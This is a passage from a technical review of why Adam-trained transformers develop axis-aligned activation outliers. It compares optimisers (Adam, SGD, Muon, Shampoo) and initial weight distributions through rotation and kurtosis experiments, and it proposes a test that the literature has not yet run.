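In the solved model, sign descent produced special axes even from a Gaussian start. Experiments on whether full Adam does the same in a transformer grew out of Tim Dettmers's finding that, in large transformer language models, certain coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues asked why these outliers lie along coordinate axes when the architecture treats all orientations of the stream alike.

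Their own model had 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through it and counted any value above 6 in absolute size as an outlier. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates produced at least one outlier, and the number grew from earlier to later layers.

### What kurtosis detects

A threshold such as 6 needs tuning, so Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis instead. They did not subtract 3, so randomly oriented features should give a value of 3 rather than 0. They computed the kurtosis of each token's vector, averaged over many tokens, and found values far above 3. When they applied one fixed random rotation to the same activations, the average fell to almost exactly 3. A rotation preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, so the heavy tails had to come from how the activations were aligned with the axes.

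The rotated copy is a useful control because kurtosis can be high even when no axis is special. Suppose that one token in 100 has a vector ten times as long as the others, and that all the vectors point in random directions. If we pool the coordinates of all the tokens, the excess kurtosis is over 70, and a rotation would not reduce it. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the kurtosis of each vector separately and then averaging, because the kurtosis of a single vector does not depend on its length.

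Kurtosis also depends far more on the size of the largest coordinates than on their number. If 1,279 coordinates follow a Gaussian and one is 20 times their standard deviation, the excess kurtosis is about 71. If instead 40 of the 1,280 coordinates are 6 times the standard deviation, it is only about 7. For a single vector of $n$ coordinates, excess kurtosis cannot exceed roughly $n-5$. Values from models of different widths, or from studies that pool tokens differently, are therefore not directly comparable, and comparisons are useful mainly within a single study.

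### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

LayerNorm was the only step of the forward pass that treated the axes differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single learned scale for the whole vector, so it works the same way in every rotated basis. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its activations had tails that were as heavy or slightly heavier. Normalisation was therefore not the cause of the heavy tails in this model, but it could still be a cause in models where the optimiser behaves differently.

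Rounding was the next possible cause. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so adding a small number to a much larger one loses digits. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. If a trained model relied on this separation, rotating its stream would make it perform worse. Elhage and colleagues multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its transpose. The loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed by much less than it varies between random seeds.

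Rounding might still matter during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer multiplies what it reads from the stream by the same matrix $R$ and what it writes back by $R^\top$. In the "independent rotations" model, each read and each write uses its own rotation. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model.

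The shared rotation is a particularly clean test because the rotated model can differ from an ordinary transformer only through rounding. Let $s$ be the stream and $c=Rs$ the vector that the layers receive. When a layer adds $R^\top W_{\text{out}}h$ to $s$, it adds $RR^\top W_{\text{out}}h=W_{\text{out}}h$ to $c$, so $c$ obeys the equations of an ordinary transformer with the same stored weights. In exact arithmetic, the gradients of those weights are also identical, and Adam takes identical steps. Rounding can differ because the computer adds up the layers' contributions in the coordinates of $s$ rather than those of $c$.

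If rounding had caused the outliers, they should have appeared in $s$, or training should have suffered. Instead, the kurtosis of $s$ was almost exactly 3, while $c$ had tails about as heavy as those of the ordinary model. The special axes follow the coordinates in which the weights are stored, not the stream's own coordinates.

With independent rotations, the stream again had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, and the vectors entering the layers had only small tails, mostly in the early layers. A single layer can apparently produce a slight preference for its own axes, but large outliers develop only when all the layers share one basis and reinforce each other. The model trained equally well without the outliers, so Elhage and colleagues regard them as a side effect of training, not something a transformer needs.

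They provisionally concluded that Adam was responsible, since its step sizes depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. But if the stored weights start from independent uniform draws, their initial distribution also depends on those coordinates. The shared rotation then moves both alignments together, so the experiment cannot show which one is responsible. The uniform start is a doubtful explanation, because it makes tails lighter than a Gaussian's, not heavier. Separating the two effects properly requires changing the optimiser while keeping the starting distribution the same.

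### The same transformer under Adam and SGD

One such comparison uses a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of short synthetic children's stories. The model is small enough to train with SGD, which is slow on transformers. Under Adam, the model developed clear outlier coordinates, and its excess kurtosis rose past 100 by the end of training. Under SGD with momentum, the excess kurtosis stayed near 0 throughout, even though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, and so had many more steps in which outliers could have developed.

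Both runs draw their initial weights from the same distribution, so the difference cannot come from the initialisation. The choice of optimiser alone can create special axes.

The first section's explanation, that a random start is extremely unlikely to put features on the axes, assumes that the starting distribution favours no direction. This is exactly true of Gaussian weights. Independent uniform weights make directions near the axes even less likely, so the explanation still holds. It could fail for a sparse start, which can confine the network to a subspace spanned by particular axes.

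The result also gives little information about any fainter traces that an axis-aligned initialisation might leave. If the token embeddings began as uniform draws and barely moved, their excess kurtosis would be close to −1.2, which is indistinguishable from zero on a chart that extends past 100. SGD does not produce Adam's outliers, but testing whether it preserves the shape of the initial distribution would require measurements on a much finer scale.

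If a model trained with Adam continued training under SGD, its special axes would probably remain. If we treat Adam's final weights as a new starting distribution, the earlier proof implies that gradient flow on a rotation-symmetric loss cannot make that distribution isotropic in any finite time, though the measurable departure from isotropy might still shrink.

It is also unclear how Adam produces a few huge coordinates, which sign descent did not do in the solved model. Elhage and colleagues' experiments with independent rotations suggest that the explanation involves interactions between many layers, which a two-layer model doesn't have.

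### A test for optimisers, and nine that sort by it

Replacing Adam with SGD changes how the optimiser treats the axes, but it also removes Adam's adjustment of its step size to the size of the gradients. Singh tried to isolate the effect of basis dependence, starting with a simple test for whether an optimiser depends on the basis.

Many optimisers take the steepest downhill step of a given size but differ in how they measure size. If rotating the hidden space never changes the measured size of a step, the optimiser is equivariant. Muon, a recent optimiser for weight matrices, corresponds to the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value (the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector). Rotation doesn't change this norm, so Muon is equivariant. Adam corresponds to the largest absolute entry, which rotation can change. For example, rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees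 lowers its largest entry from 1 to 0.71. Adam therefore doesn't meet the condition. The condition is sufficient for equivariance but not necessary, since some equivariant update rules do not come from any norm.

Singh then ran nine optimisers on a problem with many exact solutions. The task was to recover a hidden 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3, which can be built from three pairs of vectors, using random linear measurements. There were 462 measurements, twice the 231 degrees of freedom of a rank-3 matrix this size but far fewer than its 1,600 entries. The model was a product $UV^\top$, which has the same rotation symmetry as a two-layer linear network. Gradient descent started near zero tends to find low-rank solutions, so it should come close to the hidden matrix.

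Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo (which rescales gradient matrices using their accumulated products) and scalar-Adam (a version of Adam with one step size for all weights) are equivariant. They all recovered the matrix better than Adam, RMSProp, Lion, Adafactor and signum (sign descent with momentum). With each method at its best learning rate, the relative error was at most 0.313 in every equivariant run and at least 0.337 in every other run. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a hundredfold range of learning rates.

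The division was less clear in matrices of up to 256 by 256, where signum and one form of Shampoo did not fit the pattern. Signum recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate fell slowly enough. Singh's own equivariant method had an error of 0.61, worse than Adam's. Recovery depends on how quickly an optimiser grows weak components relative to strong ones, as well as on whether it is equivariant to rotations, so a low error alone does not show that an optimiser is equivariant.

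A modified version of Adam helps to separate these effects by keeping one running average of squared gradients per row of $U$ instead of one per weight. Each row holds one output's weights to all the hidden units. Rotating the hidden space mixes the numbers within a row but preserves the sum of their squares, so the modified optimiser's steps rotate with the hidden space. Different rows can still have different step sizes. This row-pooled version had an error of 0.461, compared with 0.570 for ordinary Adam and 0.201 for scalar-Adam. Restoring the symmetry closed about 30% of the gap between ordinary Adam and scalar-Adam, and Singh attributes the rest to the rows' unequal step sizes.

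Adam's dependence on the basis seems to persist even when its steps are small. Singh tested this on four hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths for every pixel, by fitting a product of two matrices to a sample of the entries. As the learning rate fell, scalar-Adam's fitted matrix came steadily closer to gradient descent's. Adam's stopped getting closer while its distance from gradient descent's was still hundreds to thousands of times the distance between two gradient descent runs with different learning rates.

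### Twins that differ only by a rotation

Singh's most direct test trains pairs of transformers that initially compute the same function. An attention head computes how strongly one token should draw on another by multiplying the tokens' vectors by a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$ and taking the dot product of the results. This depends only on the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, so rotating both matrices by the same orthogonal matrix changes the coordinates inside the head without changing any output.

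The networks had two layers with four heads each and learned addition modulo 47. Singh removed the biases and the normalisation of queries and keys so that the symmetry would be exact. Both members of a pair saw the same data in the same order, and the pairs came in four kinds:

- Gauge twins differ by a random rotation inside each head. ("Gauge" is the physicists' word for a change of coordinates that has no observable effect.)
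- Identity twins have a rotation that does nothing, as a check on the code.
- Noise twins differ by a perturbation of $10^{-7}$ in the weights, to show how far tiny errors alone drive two runs apart.
- Different-start twins have independent random weights, to show how far apart unrelated runs end up.

The noise twins are needed because training can magnify rounding errors, so two runs can drift apart even with an equivariant optimiser. Muon's gauge twins, for example, separated late in training, but its noise twins separated equally far. For SGD and scalar-Adam, the gauge twins stayed as close as the noise twins.

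At the first step, the outputs of the gauge twins trained with Adam already differed by four orders of magnitude more than those of the noise twins. By the end of training, the products $W_Q^\top W_K$ in the two networks differed by 56% of their size. This product doesn't depend on the coordinates inside the head, so the two networks computed different functions of the input and did not differ only in orientation.

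The two networks in each pair start from the same random draw, apart from the rotation, so the comparison does not depend on the distribution that the draw came from. Adam's result depends on the orientation of the particular starting weights, whether they were drawn from a Gaussian or a uniform distribution. The comparison shows that one of the assumptions behind an isotropic result fails immediately, but it does not show whether the trained axes are special in the sense that kurtosis measures.

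The separation can raise the loss when two models are merged by averaging their weights. On character-level text, merging gauge twins trained with Adam raised the loss by 0.052, even after Singh had rotated one twin to match the other as closely as possible. Merging did not measurably raise the loss for twins trained with equivariant optimisers, or for Adam twins that had shared a short initial period of training or had started from the published weights of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

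### Rotating only the optimiser's step

In another design, the network keeps its weights in the usual coordinates and only Adam works in rotated ones. At each step, the program computes the gradient, rotates it, passes it to Adam, rotates the resulting update back and applies it. With SGD, the two rotations would cancel. Zhang, Maes and colleagues found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2025) that random rotations of this kind make Adam worse at training transformers.

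Zhang and colleagues found that randomly rotating all the weights at once slowed training with Adam by 16% for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96% for a small image transformer. A matrix that rotates 124 million weights would be far too large to store, so they approximated one by combining smaller rotations with reorderings. Rotation hardly slowed the training of ResNet-50, a convolutional image network on which SGD often does better than Adam. Adam's advantage in transformers evidently depends partly on the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

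Training didn't slow down when Zhang and colleagues rotated only among weights that lead into the same unit, and GPT-2 trained slightly faster. In a matrix that reads from the residual stream, the weights leading into one unit form a vector in the stream's space, so these rotations mix the stream's coordinates. The result is consistent with Elhage and colleagues' view that a transformer doesn't need a special basis there.

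Rotating among weights that leave the same unit did slow training. The independent rotations included this kind of rotation for every matrix that writes to the stream and caused no loss of performance, so the slowdown may come from other matrices. In a matrix that feeds units with an activation function, the rotation mixes those units, and the activation function makes their axes special. The main comparison rotated all types of matrix together, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

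Some rotations improved training. Zhang and colleagues decomposed each layer's gradient matrix into its singular directions, the pairs of input and output directions that the matrix connects. They ran Adam in that basis, recomputing it every 250 steps, and GPT-2 trained noticeably faster. The standard basis is therefore better for Adam than a random one, but it isn't the best available.

They looked for a property of the loss that predicts which bases suit Adam, but the existing candidates did poorly. Several convergence proofs assume a limit on the gradient's largest entry. A random rotation lowered that maximum, which should have helped, but training slowed. Another common assumption is that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is nearly block-diagonal, meaning that weights mainly affect the gradients of other weights leading into the same unit. The largest entries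 were within these blocks, but the many small entries outside them together contributed more to how the gradient changed.

Adam trained faster in the bases where its update to each layer was closer to a scaled orthogonal matrix, whose nonzero singular values are all equal. This closeness was the best predictor of training speed. Muon computes such updates by design. The finding is a correlation, without a theory of why these updates help.

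### How small a rotation matters

Adam's sensitivity to rotation can affect what a network learns as well as how fast it learns. DePavia and colleagues proved their result for sign descent, but they also tested Adam, using a ReLU network with 200 hidden units and 10,000 data points in the plane. Rotating the data by $\pi/32$, less than 6 degrees, turned Adam's curved boundary between the classes into a straight line that was worse than gradient descent's. The same happened when the network had biases and trainable output weights, which their proof does not cover.

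In this example, Adam is biased towards richer solutions only when the data line up with the coordinates in which it works, so the bias is not a general property of Adam.

Their remedy is to run Adam in a basis computed from the network's gradients. Before training, they draw many random settings of the weights, compute the gradient at each, and use the principal axes of these gradients as the basis. If the data rotate, the gradients and their principal axes rotate as well, so Adam receives the same numbers as before. DePavia and colleagues proved that this change of basis makes the learned boundary rotate with the data for any deterministic optimiser that uses only gradients.

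The proof requires the random settings to come from an isotropic distribution, such as a Gaussian. With uniform draws, rotating the data would change which settings were likely, and the principal axes might not rotate exactly with the data. The random draws, which were meant to remove axis alignment, could therefore reintroduce it.

Shampoo gets its coordinates from the gradients of the run itself. For a weight matrix with gradient $G$, it accumulates $GG^\top$ in a matrix $L$ and $G^\top G$ in a matrix $R$, and takes the step

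$$-\eta\,L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4}.$$

If a rotation $Q$ of the input space changes $G$ to $GQ^\top$, then $L$ stays the same and $R$ becomes $QRQ^\top$. The whole step is therefore multiplied on the right by $Q^\top$, as a gradient descent step would be. DePavia and colleagues proved that Shampoo is equivariant to rotations of the data in this sense, provided the initial weights are rotated too.

They extend the argument to SOAP, which runs Adam in the basis of Shampoo's accumulated matrices. Matrix roots take a lot of computation, so practical versions update them only occasionally. The equivariance still holds with these occasional updates if the program computes the roots on the first step.

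These methods show that an optimiser can use separate step sizes for separate coordinates and still respect rotation symmetry, as long as the coordinates rotate with the problem. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) applies the same idea inside attention heads. One version gives Adam separate step sizes along axes computed from each head's weights, so the axes rotate when the weights do. Standard Adam has preferred axes because it scales each coordinate separately in a basis fixed before training.

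### Language models without outliers

A number stored in 4 bits can take only 16 different values. If one of a model's coordinates is a huge outlier, those values must cover a wide range, which leaves almost no precision for the ordinary coordinates. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to prevent outliers during training. Their models had 1.4 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the TinyStories transformer.

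Their optimiser, Muon, takes the running average of a matrix's gradients, $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, and replaces it with approximately $UV^\top$, so all the singular values become about 1. If a rotation $Q$ on the input side changes the average to $U\Sigma V^\top Q^\top$, Muon's update becomes $UV^\top Q^\top$, so the update rotates in the same way as the average. The same reasoning applies to rotations on the output side.

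Park and colleagues made two more changes to address other sources of special axes. They replaced the usual normalisation layer, which has a learned scale for each coordinate, with one that has a single learned scale. They kept Adam for the token embeddings, because Muon is slow on such large matrices, but inserted a trainable square matrix between the embeddings and the stream, and another before the output. Both matrices start out orthogonal.

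Besides spreading outliers around, the inserted matrix confines Adam's preference for axes to the embeddings' own coordinates. Call the matrix $P$, so that a token with embedding $e$ enters the stream as $Pe$. Rotating the stream by $Q$ changes $P$ to $QP$ and leaves $e$ alone. If $\delta$ is the gradient that arrives from the stream, the embedding's gradient is $P^\top\delta$ before the rotation and $P^\top Q^\top Q\delta=P^\top\delta$ after it, so Adam takes the same step in either case. With Muon optimising $P$, every update then respects rotations of the stream. If the starting distribution is also isotropic, the full recipe meets the conditions of the symmetry proof.

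To find out which changes mattered, Park and colleagues trained several versions on 100 billion tokens each.

| Training recipe | What can still single out axes of the stream | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam throughout | Optimiser, normalisation scales | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Embedding optimiser, normalisation scales | 1,575.12 |
| Muon throughout | Normalisation scales | 361.35 |
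| Muon, with Adam for embeddings and one of the two architectural changes | One of those two sources | 66.69 or 703.23, depending on the change |
| Full recipe | Neither | 0.04 |

Replacing Adam with Muon everywhere except the embeddings lowered excess kurtosis by only 13%. Excess kurtosis came close to zero only when the recipe removed every known source of it. The full recipe kept it near zero over a run of one trillion tokens and increased training time by about 2%.

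This result complements Elhage and colleagues' first test, in which they removed the per-coordinate normalisation scales but kept Adam, and the outliers stayed. Park and colleagues also tried the reverse, using Muon throughout and keeping the scales, and many outliers stayed. Adam is therefore sufficient but not necessary to create special axes. Saying that Adam causes outliers is accurate for a model like the one Elhage and colleagues modified, but incomplete for models with ordinary normalisation. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) similarly says that one must separate the optimiser's contribution to the full recipe from that of the architectural changes.

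Attention sinks are another proposed cause of outliers, but sinks alone do not force a model to have outliers. A sink is an unimportant token, such as the first one, that receives most of a head's attention, often when the head has nothing to add. Some researchers had argued that a model needs extreme activations to produce sinks, but Park and colleagues' outlier-free model still had sinks.

Rotating a trained model also shows how much of the harm from rounding comes from the axes. After plain rounding to 4 bits, the Adam-trained model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 14,475.51. With QuaRot, which rotates the activations before rounding them, it was 16.62. For the model trained with the full recipe, perplexity was 45.92 with plain rounding and 14.38 with QuaRot. The rotation only moves large values off individual coordinates, which helped the Adam-trained model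 much more.

Results with other optimisers support the same conclusion. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that a transformer with standard normalisation had a kurtosis of 25.6 under AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and 46.7 without dropout. A version trained with SOAP had a kurtosis of 5.1. In a different architecture, raising the constant $\epsilon$ in AdamW's denominator lowered the kurtosis from 29 to 16. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the step sizes more equal, which brings AdamW closer to gradient descent, so the outliers shrink as the dependence on the basis weakens.

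The effect is sometimes small. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared language models optimised with Adam and with Muon on eight benchmarks. The Muon models had lower activation kurtosis on four of them, but the differences were small, and on one benchmark the Muon model withstood rounding better despite slightly higher kurtosis. The weights had nearly identical distributions under both optimisers, so comparing only the weights would have missed the difference in the activations.

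Unlike Adam, Muon respects rotations and equalises the singular values of each update. *PolarAdamW* (Zhang, 2026) separates these two properties with a hybrid that applies Adam's coordinate-wise scaling and then Muon's equalisation. The hybrid controls singular values as Muon does but, like Adam, depends on the basis. On image classification, it beat Muon by an average of 1.93 percentage points. On a task with three-dimensional point clouds, where the architecture leaves the basis of some hidden spaces free, Muon did better at every network size. These results measure performance rather than special axes, but the hybrid could also be used to test which property of Muon suppresses outliers. If a language model trained with the hybrid developed large outliers and one trained with Muon from the same starting distribution did not, equalising the singular values could not be the reason Muon suppresses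 them.

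## Experiments that change the starting distribution

Few researchers have tested the effect of the starting distribution by changing it while keeping the optimiser fixed. The most direct comparison of Gaussian and uniform initial weights comes from Hirst and Ramgoolam, who trained 1,000 small networks from each to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. Each network had three hidden layers of 10 units and no biases, and was trained with Adam for 50 epochs (passes through the training images). They analysed the three 10-by-10 matrices after the input matrix, the last of which produces the scores for the ten digits.

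Average accuracy was 0.891 for networks with Gaussian initialisation and 0.901 for those with uniform initialisation. Hirst and Ramgoolam call these accuracies similar. The difference is small but probably real, since it is more than three standard errors with 1,000 networks in each group.

The effect may not come from the shape of the distribution, because the two initialisations also differed in spread. The Gaussian weights had a variance of 1/10, while the uniform weights used PyTorch's default limits, which give a variance of 1/30. That difference alone could change how the weights train.

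### A Gaussian model with thirteen parameters

A general Gaussian distribution over 10-by-10 matrices has 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances. Hirst and Ramgoolam required the distribution to stay the same when the rows and columns are reordered together, which leaves two parameters for the means and eleven for the variances and covariances. To fit these 13 parameters, they averaged two linear functions of the weights, such as the sum of all entries, and eleven quadratic ones, such as the sum of squared entries, over the 1,000 matrices. Independent Gaussian weights with mean zero are a special case, in which a single variance fixes all 13 parameters.

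This special case was a good description of both ensembles before training but a poor one afterwards. The weights grew, most in the later matrices, and their means moved away from zero.

| Matrix | Sum of squares, Gaussian start | Sum of squares, uniform start | Mean trained weight, Gaussian start | Mean trained weight, uniform start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 → 14 | 3.3 → 8.9 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
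| Second | 10 → 19 | 3.3 → 14 | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| Third | 10 → 27 | 3.3 → 19 | −0.063 | −0.063 |

Hirst and Ramgoolam measured how far each ensemble had moved in standard errors of its own starting distribution. Averaged over the 13 functions and the three matrices, the Gaussian ensemble moved 64 standard errors and the uniform one 234. Much of this difference arises because the uniform ensemble started narrower and so had smaller standard errors. The largest movements were in the third matrix's sum of squares, which moved 372 standard errors in the Gaussian ensemble and 1,651 in the uniform one, though it rose by similar amounts, about 17 and 16.

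They also used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must be moved to match another and has the same units for both ensembles. The uniform ensemble moved further in every layer by this measure too. But its weights started smaller and grew towards a similar size, so we would expect this even if shape made no difference.

### Could one still tell the two starts apart?

The variance of the trained weights still depends on the starting distribution. The Gaussian ensemble began with three times the variance of the uniform one and finished with roughly one and a half times. This gap would be at least six standard errors in every matrix even if the standard deviation of the sum of squares across networks were as large as its mean.

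During training, the weight distributions from the uniform and Gaussian starts became more alike in shape. At initialisation, the fitted Gaussian model overestimates the sum of fourth powers of uniform weights by about five times the standard deviation between networks. Hirst and Ramgoolam found that this mismatch shrank quickly and ended well below one standard deviation. On average, the model's predictions of cubic and quartic functions of the weights improved during training from the uniform start and worsened from the Gaussian start.

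A trace of the uniform start could remain even if the mismatch is well below one standard deviation. Suppose that each trained weight in the first matrix is its starting value plus an independent Gaussian change. The starting values then account for 3.3/8.9, or 37%, of the variance, and the earlier formula gives an excess kurtosis of $-1.2\times0.37^2$, or about −0.17. This would change the sum of fourth powers by only 0.17 standard deviations, which the published criterion is too coarse to detect. The data could still be used to detect it, because the average over 1,000 networks has a standard error about 32 times smaller than that standard deviation, which would put the change more than five standard errors from zero.

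Hirst and Ramgoolam also trained networks with 10, 40, 160 and 640 units in each of two hidden layers. The 13-parameter model fit less well as width increased, mostly in the sums of cubes and fourth powers. All these networks started from Gaussian weights, so there is no uniform ensemble to compare them with at the widths where kurtosis is easiest to measure.

### An isotropic start with an anisotropic result

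The mean weights in the table show that the Gaussian ensemble did not remain isotropic. An isotropic distribution must have mean zero, because a nonzero mean would point in a particular direction. After training from the Gaussian start, the mean weight was more than 30 standard errors from zero in all three matrices, so the direction in which all coordinates are equal had become special.

This is consistent with the invariance proof, which doesn't cover Adam or activation functions that act on each unit separately. Either could create special directions however the weights are initialised.

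The two causes can be separated in the third matrix. The loss turns the ten scores into probabilities, and for every image its gradients with respect to the scores sum to zero. If the scores have no activation function of their own, as is usual, gradient descent never changes the sum of the ten weights leaving a hidden unit, so the average of that sum over many runs would stay at zero. Adam rescales the ten gradients separately, so its steps need not sum to zero. Assuming the scores have no activation function, Adam produces the mean of −0.063, which is the same for both starting distributions.

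The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an axis-aligned start gives the trained network a preferred basis. The starting distributions differ in both shape and spread, and the optimiser and activation function single out the axes whichever distribution is used.

### Size matters more than angle

Tsikouras and colleagues used plain SGD, which removes one of these problems. Their theorems describe how neurons turn towards two target directions and divide the fitted function between them. The theorems restrict the neurons' starting angles and sizes, so the team ran ablations to see which restrictions matter in practice. Each condition had 20 runs of a two-layer ReLU network with 16 neurons and 20 inputs.

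In the baseline, every run fitted the target, and the worst-aligned neuron typically finished within 1 degree of its target direction. The average absolute error in the logarithm of a neuron's share was 0.09 for the predicted shares, compared with 0.36 for a guess that all neurons with the same output sign have equal shares.

They first removed the 120-degree limit on the starting angle, which changed the error by less than 0.001. They then forced a quarter of the neurons, and finally all of them, to start between about 127 and 154 degrees away. Every run still aligned and fitted, though the error in the shares rose to 0.13 and 0.19 respectively. Neurons that start pointing the wrong way must first shrink in that direction, which makes their final share more sensitive to small disturbances.

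Next they varied the magnitudes. Letting the two layers' weight sizes vary independently within the 25% the theorem allows made no noticeable difference. They also tried very unequal layers, Gaussian output weights, and small Gaussian weights in both layers. All these runs fitted the target, and the error was between 0.14 and 0.18 for the neurons that kept their output sign. Typically one neuron per run changed sign because its output weight had started close to zero. That neuron supplied less than 0.3% of the total.

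The overall size of the initial weights had a much larger effect. Between a quarter of the baseline size and five times it, every run succeeded. At 20 times, no run fitted the target within 15,000 steps, and the worst neuron was 12 degrees from its target direction. At 100 times, the worst neuron was 46 degrees away. With Xavier normal initialisation, which makes the weight vectors roughly 200 times as long as the baseline's, no run fitted the target and the neurons did not align.

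Every run succeeded with small Gaussian weights and none did with Xavier normal weights, although both distributions are Gaussian. Experiments that compare distributions of different shapes must therefore match their scales, or an effect of scale may be mistaken for an effect of shape. The ablations do not include an axis-aligned initialisation, such as uniform or random-sign weights, so they do not show whether shape itself matters.

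Tsikouras and colleagues use "uniform" and "rotated uniform" to describe the inputs, not the weights. They drew each input coordinate from a uniform distribution and, in the rotated condition, applied a fixed random rotation to the data. With 16 neurons, the median error in the shares was 0.067 without the rotation and 0.080 with it, so aligning the data with the axes made little difference.

### A start that changed what the network represented

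The initialisation can also affect how much of a network's hidden space is used for a feature. In *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks*, Ali, Liò and Vicary (2025) trained an autoencoder on images of digits in two typefaces. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short hidden vector, here with eight coordinates, and reconstructs the input from it. They also trained an 8-by-8 matrix $R$ to map a digit's hidden vector in one typeface to its hidden vector in the other.

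Swapping typefaces twice restores the original, so the loss pushed $R^2$ towards the identity. The eigenvalues of $R$ then have to be close to 1 or −1. The swap leaves hidden directions with eigenvalue 1 unchanged and reverses those with eigenvalue −1.

When $R$ started from independent Gaussian entries, three of five runs ended with four eigenvalues of −1 and four of 1, and the other two ended with three of −1 and five of 1. When $R$ started from the identity plus Gaussian noise, runs ended with splits such as two of −1 and six of 1. All the eigenvalues of the identity are 1, and Ali and colleagues suggest that this strong initial bias kept training from exploring other solutions.

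This is a change in content, not orientation. Rotating the hidden space turns $R$ into $QRQ^\top$, which has the same eigenvalues. The counts therefore measure how many independent directions respond to the typeface, but not how those directions are oriented relative to the axes.

Ali and colleagues compared two initialisations and found that they lead to different representations. Both treat all orientations of the hidden space alike, rather than favouring its axes, because rotating that space changes neither the distribution of Gaussian noise nor the identity matrix.

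### Near misses

A decisive experiment would train a model with rotation symmetry using SGD from Gaussian, uniform, orthogonal and deterministic initialisations, and measure whether the hidden features line up with the axes. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind, although several come close.

In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) measured the right quantity, the excess kurtosis of the activations, but used a different optimiser, a variant of Shampoo called KL Shampoo. They trained 24-layer transformers with 194 million parameters. After 50,000 steps, the average excess kurtosis was 186 from the default initialisation and 114 from an orthogonal one. The values already differed after 12,000 steps, at 56 and 39. With AdamW and the default initialisation, the kurtosis reached 23,142, so in this model the optimiser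 mattered far more than the initialisation.

The reduction from 186 to 114 is hard to attribute to isotropy. If the default initialisation was Gaussian, both initialisations were isotropic. If it was uniform, switching to orthogonal matrices also made each matrix's singular values equal. The orthogonal scheme also relates pairs of attention matrices at the start of training, so that their product is close to a multiple of the identity.

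Ji and colleagues give a theoretical reason why orthogonal and Gaussian starts could differ, although both are isotropic. A matrix that mixes many coordinates makes each output closer to Gaussian, and an orthogonal matrix does this while preserving lengths. In their simplified analysis, an update that equalises singular values, as Muon's does, keeps an orthogonal matrix within order $\eta$ of orthogonality, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For sign descent at width $d$, the bound is of order $\eta\sqrt d+\eta^2d$. For transformers without residual connections, they predict activations close to Gaussian from an orthogonal start but not from a Gaussian one.

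The shape of the initial weight distribution can determine which function SGD learns. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) tests this on the full parity, the product of all the input coordinates. Networks with random-sign weights learned it. Adding Gaussian noise to those weights lowered the accuracy, and more noise lowered it further. Networks failed to learn the parity when a fraction of the random signs were set to zero, or when the weights were drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2. An axis-aligned distribution therefore isn't enough for learning the parity, and random signs seem to be a special case. These experiments measure accuracy on a target defined by the input axes, so they don't show how the hidden space is oriented.

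*Symmetry-via-Duality* (2021) varied how strongly the initial weights broke a rotation symmetry by giving some of them a non-zero mean. It found that more symmetry at the start improved accuracy on images of clothing, but it did not measure axis alignment. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021) examined networks initialised from Gaussian, orthogonal, one-sided and U-shaped distributions. In all four cases, the hidden activations, when projected onto their principal components, were organised in a way related to reward. Principal components rotate with the data, so this projection looks the same however the hidden space is oriented.

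*Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) recommends accounting for the symmetry of the initialisation, but its own comparisons vary the symmetry of the activation function.

### Specifying the missing test

Singh's factored model, $UV^\top$, is a suitable place to start because its hidden space has exact rotation symmetry. The network has 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a hidden width of 64, 256 or 1,024. The target contains four features of equal strength, each connecting one input direction $q$ to one output direction $p$. The experimenter trains the network using SGD with small initial weights and a small learning rate, then records the hidden vector $V^\top q$ for each feature and computes the excess kurtosis of its coordinates.

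The model with one input and one output suggests what to expect. From a small start, a feature's hidden vector grows along the sum of its two starting vectors, $U_0^\top p+V_0^\top q$. With four features in a wide layer, these sums are nearly perpendicular, so the features should interfere little. If the starting weights are independent with excess kurtosis $k$, the rule for adding fourth cumulants gives

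$$\text{excess kurtosis of the hidden vector}\;\approx\;\frac{k}{4}\Big(\sum_i p_i^4+\sum_i q_i^4\Big).$$

When each feature connects one input to one output, both sums are 1 and the result is $k/2$. When $p$ and $q$ are random directions in 100 dimensions, each sum is about 0.03 and the result is much smaller. The experiment should therefore include both kinds of target.

| Start, with equal variance | Single-coordinate features | Random feature directions |
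|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 |
| Random orthogonal | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform, hidden space then randomly rotated | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | −0.6 | −0.02 |
| Random signs | −1 | −0.03 |
| Sparse, one weight in ten non-zero | 13.5 | 0.4 |

The most informative comparison is between a network with uniformly drawn initial weights and a copy with one random rotation applied to its hidden space. Both networks have the same weight sizes, singular values and initial function, and under SGD they learn the same function at the same speed. They differ only in their orientation relative to the axes, so this comparison removes every confound in the experiments above.

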